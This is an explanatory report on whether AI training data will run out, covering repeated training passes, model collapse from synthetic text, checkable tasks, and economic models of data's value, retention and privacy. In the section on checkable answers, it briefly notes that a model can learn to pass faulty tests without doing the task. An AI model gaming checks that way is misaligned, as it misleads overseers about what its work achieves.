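Here *U* is the number of different tokens and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass. The constant *R*\*, estimated at about 15, sets how quickly repeats lose their value.

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of new text |
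|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the original |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| No limit | 16 times |

Training a model four times on the same text is nearly as good as training it once on four times as much text, but going from 16 passes to 40 adds much less. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes the gains from early repeats, so those repeats will not postpone the date when developers run out of text.

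The formula overestimates the benefit of many passes, because a model can start memorising its training text and become worse at predicting new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, used only 200 million tokens to look for ways to prevent this when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful. First, they made the penalty on large parameter values, which discourages memorising, up to 30 times stronger than usual. Then they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that with unlimited computing power, the combined method would do as well as ordinary training on 5.17 times as much text. A single small model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so the final system need not take much computing power to run.

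Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second training task that hid random words in the text. This improved results about as much as having 1.3 times as much text would, in addition to the gain from the stronger penalty. They also found that a shortage of text harms large models more than small ones. Hoffmann's formula leaves this out because it adds the effects of model size and data separately.

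Both results come from small experiments. The largest published datasets are about 180,000 times the size of the one Kim and colleagues mainly used. The group also tested somewhat larger amounts of text and predicted that the savings would persist, but nobody has published a test near the scale of the leading models.

### Machine-written text and model collapse

AI systems can produce text far more cheaply than people can. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing about 37 trillion words a year.

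The danger is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models become steadily worse. Rare cases disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 describes an unusual disease, and a model learns from 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 37%. If that happens, and the next model learns only from this model's output, it can't learn about the disease either. The output also becomes less varied in general. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the standard mathematical example, in which each model fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one, and the curve eventually shrinks to a single point.

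Whether models collapse depends on what happens to the original data. A simple example is a model that only estimates an average from a fixed number of samples, then generates new samples around its estimate. The first estimate, made from real data, has an error with variance *v*. If each generation learns only from the one before, each adds an independent error with the same variance, so the total variance after *T* generations is *Tv*.

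Now suppose that developers keep all the earlier data, including the real samples, and each generation adds an equal amount. The newest samples make up half of the data in the second generation, a third in the next, and so on, which reduces each new error by the same fraction. The variance is then

$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \dots\right) < 1.65\,v$$

however long the process continues. Developers could also throw away the old data but include some newly collected real samples each time. If real samples make up a fraction *a*, only $1-a$ of the previous error carries over, and the variance can't exceed $v/(1-(1-a)^2)$.

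| What each generation learns from | Variance after 10 generations | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 10*v* | 100*v* | None |
| 1% new real data | 9*v* | 44*v* | 50*v* |
| 10% new real data | 4.6*v* | 5.3*v* | 5.3*v* |
| All earlier data, kept | 1.5*v* | 1.6*v* | 1.6*v* |

Language models are far more complicated than the simple example, but the research follows a similar pattern. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models learn only from synthetic data, and that accumulating real data reduces it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. In the simple example, 1% real data limits the error, but the limit is rather high.

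A more pessimistic result appears in *Context Collapse* (2026), which cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This is consistent with the results on mixing, because a model's error can stay limited and still stop falling. If a fixed share of the data comes from a source that is always wrong in the same direction, adding more of the same mixture cannot remove the mistake. The proof is therefore a reason for caution about uncorrected synthetic data, especially for developers who expect very large datasets to keep bringing small gains.

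The web resembles the case in which old data is kept, because human-written pages from before 2022 still exist and developers can store copies. But new human text is becoming harder to separate from AI text. *Model Collapse* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, cites a Pew finding that more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship. Such signs can be misleading, so the true share is uncertain.

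Developers already use synthetic data without obvious collapse. Infobae's *Elon Musk advierte sobre el límite de datos disponibles* (2026) lists Microsoft's Phi-4, Google's Gemma models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models trained partly on it. The company Writer trained a model almost entirely on synthetic data for a reported $700,000, compared with an estimated $4.6 million for a similar model trained on real data. But a small model can learn a lot from text written by a stronger one. Developers of the strongest model don't have that option, so their synthetic text has to contain something their model has not already learned.

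### Answers that a program can check

Checking a model's output can supply that new information. Suppose a model solves a difficult programming problem in 5% of its attempts. In 100 attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once. A program can run all 100 solutions and keep only those that pass its tests. Training on these teaches the model to solve reliably what it previously solved only occasionally, whereas training on every attempt would teach it mostly mistakes. The proofs of model collapse mostly assume that nobody selects the output in this way.

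Villalobos and colleagues judged that synthetic data had shown the most promise in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and the rules determined who won. AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from machine-generated examples alone. Neither needed more human text, and both could produce more training material with more computing power.

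This source of data has limits too. If a model never solves a problem, it has no success to learn from, so developers need problems that are difficult but within reach. Major technology companies are spending huge sums on experts to write such problems, according to 아시아경제. The tests can also be faulty, and a model can learn to pass them without doing the task. Learning is often slow as well, because a long programming attempt may produce only a single pass or fail, while ordinary text provides a correct answer for every token.

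The most serious limit is that no program can reliably grade a legal argument or a choice of research topic. Villalobos and colleagues were unsure in 2024 whether success with synthetic data would extend to such work. METR found that models still do worse where success depends on judgement, which suggests that the success has extended only partly.

### Images, video and private data

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its videos to 1,350 trillion, counting each image or second of video as roughly 30 tokens. Adding these to the unfiltered text would give about four times as much data as text alone, but they concluded that this would not prevent a shortage. If data use grows 2.4-fold a year, four times the data would last only about 20 months longer. Even that assumes a second of video is as useful for training a language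 model as 30 tokens of text, which nobody has shown.

Private messages and posts on closed platforms would add about a year and a half, by their estimate. But using them would seriously violate people's privacy, and competing companies control different parts of the data. Scientific records such as genome sequences are far larger, though it is unclear how much they would help a model with language or reasoning.

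The same calculation applies to using text more efficiently. The fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues found would extend growth by nearly two years, and Xu's method by about four months. If both worked at full scale, combined perfectly and applied equally to images and video, they would multiply the effective supply about 28-fold, enough for less than four years of growth. A one-off gain can only delay the end of exponential growth. To sustain it, developers need methods that become more efficient every year, or a source of data that grows along with computing power, such as attempts at tasks whose answers can be checked.

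### Where the gains since 2024 came from

More text probably explains only a small part of AI's progress since 2024. Under the re-estimated scaling law, increasing the training data from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to Qwen3's 36 trillion cuts the error that more data could remove from 0.032 to 0.023. This is a drop of more than a quarter, but it lowers the total error by only about 0.5%. Even if some valuable skills barely affect the average error, it would be surprising if this change had caused time horizons to grow about tenfold a year.

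The timing also points to reinforcement learning, because the jump in Epoch AI's comparison of trends came with reasoning models, which developers trained further by rewarding successful attempts at problems, many of them in mathematics and programming. Text still matters, because reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained on text, and a better starting model solves harder problems and so has more successes to learn from. Developers also increasingly include machine-written text in the initial training data, which partly mixes the two sources. Nobody outside the companies can divide the gains between them precisely, but the largest change since 2024 seems to have been in what models learn from, rather than in how much human text they see.

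A projection based on text alone would therefore have been too low, and it would also predict a slowdown soon. Developers can still build larger models once a training run uses all the available text, but Epoch AI calculated that the extra gains would level off at the equivalent of about 100 times more computing power. At recent growth rates, that is less than three years of ordinary progress, and the gains would come more and more slowly. The calculation uses Hoffmann's formula, so the gains would level off sooner if Xu and colleagues are right that data scarcity harms large models more.

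Projecting the recent trend forward avoids that mistake but assumes that checkable tasks can keep replacing text. That is reasonable for programming and mathematics but much less so for skills that models learn mainly from human writing. If practice on checkable problems also improves judgement, running out of text may have little noticeable effect. Otherwise, capability could keep growing exponentially in some kinds of work while levelling off in others.

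## What each projection implies for the benefits of large-scale data use

A more accurate prediction is useful only if somebody makes a better decision because of it. A shop that forecasts demand well throws away less food, and a hospital with a better test gives fewer healthy people unnecessary treatment. Economists have two main models of how these gains grow as data accumulate, and only one of them includes a limit on the gains.

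### A ceiling on prediction

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, treat data as records of past transactions that help firms predict what will work next. Conditions keep changing, so in each period a firm has to choose a production method without knowing which one is best. The quality of its product falls with the square of its error. In the simplest version,

$$\text{expected quality} = \bar{A} - \frac{1}{\Omega} - \sigma_u^2$$

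Here $\bar{A}$ is the quality that a perfect guess would give, and $\Omega$ is the precision of the firm's predictions, which rises with data. The last term, $\sigma_u^2$, is the error from events nobody could have foreseen. Unlimited data would shrink $1/\Omega$ to zero, but quality would still stop at $\bar{A} - \sigma_u^2$.

Farboodi and Veldkamp conclude that better prediction alone can't keep an economy growing. It could do so only if the future followed entirely from data that people can already observe and perfect foresight made output infinite. They consider both conditions implausible. An economy that knew tomorrow's conditions exactly could at best produce today what it would otherwise have produced tomorrow, which is a finite amount.

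Data also go out of date. If a firm learns nothing new, the share of its knowledge that it loses in one period is

$$1 - \frac{1}{\rho^2 + \sigma_\theta^2\,\Omega}$$

where $\rho$ measures how persistent conditions are and $\sigma_\theta^2$ how much they shift at random. With $\rho$ at 1 and $\sigma_\theta^2$ at 0.1, a firm with a precision of 1 loses 9% of its knowledge, and a firm with a precision of 100 loses 91%. The firms that predict best therefore need the most new data just to stay where they are.

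A single firm can still grow very fast for a while, because better predictions lead to better products, more sales and more data. Its stock of knowledge can follow an S-curve, and it may sell at a loss early on to gather data. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare these early losses to those of Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it made a profit. An investor who extrapolated from the steep part of such a curve would overestimate the firm's later growth.

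The ceiling disappears if firms use data for research. Each period's improvement then becomes the starting point for the next, so prediction error limits the size of each advance but not the number of advances. If each advance adds a limited amount to quality, even exponentially growing data would eventually bring only steady gains. If each advance multiplies quality instead, growth could be exponential. These results depend on records of ordinary transactions helping people discover new technology, which the model assumes but does not test.

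### Many users at once

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, start from a different property of data. Two people can't eat the same apple, but any number of firms can use the same medical records at the same time. In their basic model, a firm's output is

$$Y = D^{\eta} L$$

where *D* is data, *L* is labour and $\eta$ measures how important data are. Doubling the data raises output by the same percentage however much the firm already has, so there is no ceiling.

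The table compares the two models using invented numbers. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, quality starts at 1, better data could add at most 0.2, and precision rises in proportion to data. In Jones and Tonetti's model, $\eta$ is 0.05 and labour stays the same.

| Amount of data | Quality with a ceiling | Output without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 times | 1.18 | 1.12 |
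| 100 times | 1.198 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 times | 1.1998 | 1.41 |

The model with a ceiling gives the larger gain at first, so evidence of large early benefits does not favour unlimited returns.

Jones and Tonetti chose the constant exponent because it makes the mathematics easier, and they suspect that wide sharing would raise output even if returns were bounded. With the ceiling, however, the benefit depends on how much data each holder has. If ten similar hospitals pool their records, each gains 12% in the model without a ceiling, whatever its size. In the model with the ceiling, hospitals with the starting amount of data gain 18%, and those with 100 times as much gain less than 0.2%.

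Even without a ceiling, benefits may not follow an exponential projection of data forever. In this example, output would grow by 5.6% a year if data tripled every year. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, each unit that people consume generates one piece of data, so data can't outgrow the economy for long. Wider sharing would then raise output once, by letting every firm use existing data.

### What data have been worth to firms

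In *The Missing Value of Data*, Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026) estimate how much value data add to the US economy that official statistics miss. They use the accuracy of firms' revenue forecasts as a proxy for how well those firms predict in general, and estimate how accuracy affects profits. The missing value is about 1.5% of GDP and has been fairly stable for two decades. Firms' stores of data almost certainly grew much faster than the economy over that time, so the data seem to have grown exponentially while their benefit grew much more slowly. Bhutani and colleagues attribute the stability to diminishing returns and to precise knowledge going out of date faster.

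The estimate is uncertain. Farboodi and Veldkamp, who also use firms' forecast errors, estimate the missing value at 3–6% of GDP a year between 2003 and 2018. Neither method would fully measure the value of a medical discovery or an AI model that makes other companies more productive.

Data can also be worth more to a firm than to the public. An advertiser may use it to win a customer whom a competitor would have served equally well. Farboodi and Veldkamp include an extreme case in which competitors' losses completely cancel the gains, although every firm still has a reason to collect data.

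### Shops and search engines

Measurements inside companies show that the returns depend on which data a company adds. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) studied Amazon's sales forecasts. Statistical theory suggested that errors should fall both as Amazon recorded a product for longer and as it recorded more products. Longer histories improved the forecasts, but more products made almost no difference. According to Jones and Tonetti, forecasts for a given product improved with the square root of the number of weeks on record.

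Under a square-root relationship, halving the error takes four times as much history. A product with one year of sales needs three more years, and halving the error again takes another twelve. Buying more storage can't speed this up, because a product gains only one year of sales history each year. A projection of Amazon's total data would have greatly overstated the improvement in its forecasts, because the total grows with every new product in the catalogue.

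Evidence from web search is similar. Jones and Tonetti report that Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found little sign of a large loss in accuracy when search engines kept users' records for a shorter time. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) cites work by Andreas Krause and Eric Horvitz in which each additional fact about a user improved personalised search by less than the one before. These results concern average accuracy, which could hide a loss that matters to someone typing an unusual query, since such a query may appear only once in several months of records.

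Search companies test changes by showing two versions of a page to randomly chosen users. Jones and Tonetti mention evidence that the results are very uneven, with a few changes bringing very high returns. When results are this uneven, a company gains more from testing many ideas on a modest number of users each than from measuring a few ideas very precisely.

### Proteins, genes and supernovae

Protein structure prediction is the best-known case of old scientific data becoming far more useful. Since 1971, laboratories have deposited the protein structures they measure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that transformed the field in 2020, was trained on about 170,000 of these structures and a much larger set of protein sequences. A common estimate is that each structure costs roughly $100,000 to determine, so repeating the experiments would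 cost about $17 billion. Few companies would have paid that much to train a single model.

The archive had grown for decades before anyone built such a system, so its size alone can't explain the result. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues, who built an open version of AlphaFold 2, found that about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the training data, were enough to reach nearly the same accuracy early in training. A new method made the existing data more valuable, and many more structures of the same kind might have added fairly little.

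Genetic prediction has a clearer record of how results change as samples grow. In 2010 an international group used data from about 184,000 people to find genetic variants that explained roughly 10% of the differences in height between people. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues used data from 5.4 million people and explained 40% of the differences among those of European ancestry. The share explained rose about fourfold with a sample about thirty times as large, and 40% is close to the most that common variants can explain.

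Twin studies suggest that inheritance accounts for about 80% of the differences in height, which leaves much still to explain. But another five million similar samples would add little. Finding rare variants usually requires reading people's whole genomes, a different kind of data. About three-quarters of the 2022 sample had European ancestry, so the variants found in it explained only 10–20% of the differences among people of other ancestries. Adding a participant from a group that geneticists have rarely studied therefore helps much more than adding another of European ancestry.

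The astronomer Graham (2011) proposes that the usefulness of scientific data follows an S-curve. For example, ten supernovae (exploding stars) of one type were enough to suggest that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The next observations strengthened the case, and later ones mostly repeated it. He adds that a new theory can make old data useful again, and something like this has since happened. In 2024 and 2025 astronomers combined supernova catalogues, which could add little to the original question, with new maps of galaxies and found hints that the force behind the acceleration changes over time.

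Farboodi and Veldkamp's formula helps explain these cases. More of the same data reduces $1/\Omega$, which is already small after a long period of collection. A new kind of data can reduce $\sigma_u^2$, the error that seemed unpredictable, as when a shop that has used only its past sales starts using weather forecasts. Diminishing returns then start again from a higher level. An exponential projection of the total number of records doesn't show which kind of data is being added, because a duplicate counts as much as the first record of its kind.

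### Five years of growing data

The following comparison is an illustration, not a forecast. It follows usable data, meaning data that add information, along three paths for five years. If the trend continues, usable data triple every year and reach 243 times today's amount. If growth levels off, they reach ten times today's amount after a little over two years and stay there. If growth speeds up, they triple in the first year and the growth factor then rises by 26% a year, which brings them to about 2,500 times today's amount.

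When error follows a scaling law, multiplying the data by *k* leaves a fraction $k^{-\beta}$ of the error that more data can remove. The table gives that fraction for four values of $\beta$. The values 0.28 and 0.37 are the original and corrected estimates for language models, and 0.5 is the square-root rule for simple averages. The lowest, 0.125, comes from *Big Data* (Succi and Coveney, 2018), which shows how slowly some estimates improve when rare, extreme events dominate them. At that value, halving the removable error takes 256 times as much data.

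| Path | Data after five years | β = 0.125 | β = 0.28 | β = 0.37 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 10 times | 75% | 52% | 43% | 32% |
| Continues | 243 times | 50% | 21% | 13% | 6% |
| Speeds up | 2,500 times | 38% | 11% | 6% | 2% |

With $\beta$ at 0.28, the fastest path ends with 250 times as much data as the slowest, but its removable error is still about a fifth as large. Every tenfold increase in data roughly halves this error, so each increase removes less than the one before. The first removes 48% of the original error, whereas going from 243 to 2,500 times the original data removes only about 10% of it.

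The same arithmetic supports those who doubt that exponential inputs bring exponential gains, and it implies even less than the steady gains they expect. On the continuing path, the removable error falls by 26 points in the first year, then by 19, 14, 11 and 8. The yearly benefits would stay steady only if each remaining mistake became more valuable to fix.

For a language model trained on ten trillion tokens, only about 2% of the total error is removable, so the choice among the three paths changes the total by less than 1%. Some valuable skills may still depend on that removable part.

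### When the remaining error matters

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, explain why benefits need not shrink as fast as error does. Some products, such as self-driving cars, are worth little until they perform well enough. If a product becomes usable when its removable error falls to a quarter of today's level, and $\beta$ is 0.28, it needs about 140 times as much data. The continuing path reaches that amount after four and a half years and the accelerating path after three and a half. The path that levels off never reaches it, so for this product a stall would do far more harm than a speed-up would do good.

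The benefit also depends on how many people are affected. A fraud detector that wrongly blocks one payment in 1,000 would make a million mistakes a year at a bank that handles a billion payments. Assuming that more data could in principle prevent all of these mistakes, after five years the bank would make about 520,000 a year if its data level off, 210,000 if they keep tripling and 110,000 if growth speeds up. A small firm with 10,000 payments a year would go from ten mistakes to about five, two or one in the same three cases. The bank could reasonably pay for the last tenfold increase in data, but the small firm could not.

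Small improvements near the limit can also make a new use possible. Tucker and colleagues point out that when a system is almost always right, other systems can build on its output. Their example is Alipay's face recognition, which lets people pay by smiling. A slightly less accurate version might be good enough for sorting photographs but not for transferring money.

These effects explain why large companies keep collecting data even when the average return is low. Methods that need less data would let smaller competitors offer products they can't offer now, but large companies might gain even more, because each improvement would reach more customers. Slow adoption can still delay the benefits to users, as it has in software, whichever projection for data holds.

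### Collecting, keeping and sharing

Exponential growth in data makes old records matter less. If a company's data triples every year, the data it has today will make up only 0.4% of its stock in five years. Deleting everything more than two years old would remove 11% of the stock and raise the removable error by about 3%. If growth has stalled by then, nearly all the data will be more than two years old, and the same rule would delete it.

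*Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (2021) reaches a related result in a model where data help firms innovate. Long-run growth is about the same whether old data accumulate or expire every period, because the stock of data and the yearly additions to it eventually grow at the same rate. Biega and Finck report that Google began deleting new users' web activity by default after 3 or 18 months, and they see this as a sign that short retention can work in practice.

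Long histories are the main exception. Under the square-root rule, a shop that cut its sales records from eight years to two would double its forecast error, no matter how many new products it had added. Climate records and patients' medical histories are similar, since nobody can go back and measure the missing years. If the trend continues, it therefore makes sense to delete routine records, such as clicks, and keep long series and unusual observations.

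If growth levels off, sharing becomes the cheapest way to get more data. If ten firms pooled equal stocks of data that don't overlap, each would have ten times as much, and removable error would fall by nearly half. Firms may refuse because their data could help a competitor replace them. Jones and Tonetti find that this hoarding can harm society. In their examples, output and welfare come close to the best possible if consumers own their data and can sell it to many firms. That result assumes people can judge what their privacy is worth. The Protein Data Bank shows that sharing can also work without a market, when scientists and journals make it a condition of publishing.

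A levelling-off would also make careful selection of training data more valuable. Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, cite experiments in which models trained without 25–30% of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of 1.28 million labelled pictures, lost no accuracy. They estimate that researchers trained models on the full collection about 46,000 times between 2017 and 2025, using around 5.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Storing a copy for each run for a year would take only about 0.36 gigawatt-hours, so a smaller dataset saves energy mainly by shortening training. Choosing the pictures also takes energy, and only one of the ten selection methods they examined came with a measurement of the energy saved.

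If growth speeds up, the source of the new data matters most. Data from machine attempts at mathematics and programming contain little about anyone's private life, so growth from those sources could reduce the need for personal records, while growth from cameras, phones and medical sensors would increase it. Farboodi and Veldkamp recommend that statisticians measure data used for research separately from other data, as they already do with research spending. Governments that expect growth to speed up would have the most reason to do this, because in their model data can lead to lasting growth only through research.

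### Privacy and rare cases

Diminishing returns strengthen the case for privacy. The harm from a leak grows with the number of people whose records a company holds, while the benefit of each additional record shrinks, so at some point collecting more data does more harm than good. European law already requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. Biega and Finck argue that this rule is compatible with modern AI, and describe methods that predict how much accuracy more data would add and stop collecting when the gain is too small. In other experiments, researchers shuffled some search queries or product ratings between users' profiles and still gave people good personal recommendations.

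A decision to collect personal data is also hard to reverse. Once a company has trained a model on the data, removing one person's influence can require expensive retraining. If the benefit is uncertain, that is a reason to wait, since the company can usually start collecting later.

The best reply is that more data can help a few people a lot even when it helps the average user little. Suppose one group has 100,000 records, another has 100, and the error for each falls with the square root of its number of records, giving errors of about 0.3% and 10%. If the company deletes half of all records at random, the errors rise to about 0.4% and 14%. The average error across all users would barely change, but the small group would lose four percentage points of accuracy. Biega and Finck acknowledge this problem, citing studies in which limiting data affected some individuals and demographic groups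 more than others.

This justifies collecting more data about rare cases rather than about everyone. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 will appear about ten times in a million medical records. Finding 90 more patients would take about nine million more records, nearly all of them from people who don't have the disease. A specialist register shared between hospitals could find the same patients with far less intrusion. But it couldn't discover a disease that nobody has described, so some broad collection would still be useful in medicine.

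Rare cases are the hardest to keep anonymous. Removing names does little to hide a patient who is the only person in a region with a certain condition. Fairness is also hard to check, because companies can't tell whether a system works badly for a minority without a record of who belongs to it. Keeping data on people's own devices and sharing only summaries reduces the risk of identifying someone, but a summary of three patients may still reveal who they are.

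Privacy can also affect how much data exist. In the growth model of *Endogenous Growth Under Multiple Uses of Data* (2021), people's concern for privacy limits what data can contribute, even without any ceiling on prediction. Jones and Tonetti cite a study in which genetic testing spread further where patients controlled who else could see their results. They also warn that a strict limit on firms' use of data could do more harm than the added privacy is worth, because it would prevent many firms from using the same records. Giving patients control may therefore increase the supply of scarce data, such as the genomes of people whom earlier studies left out.
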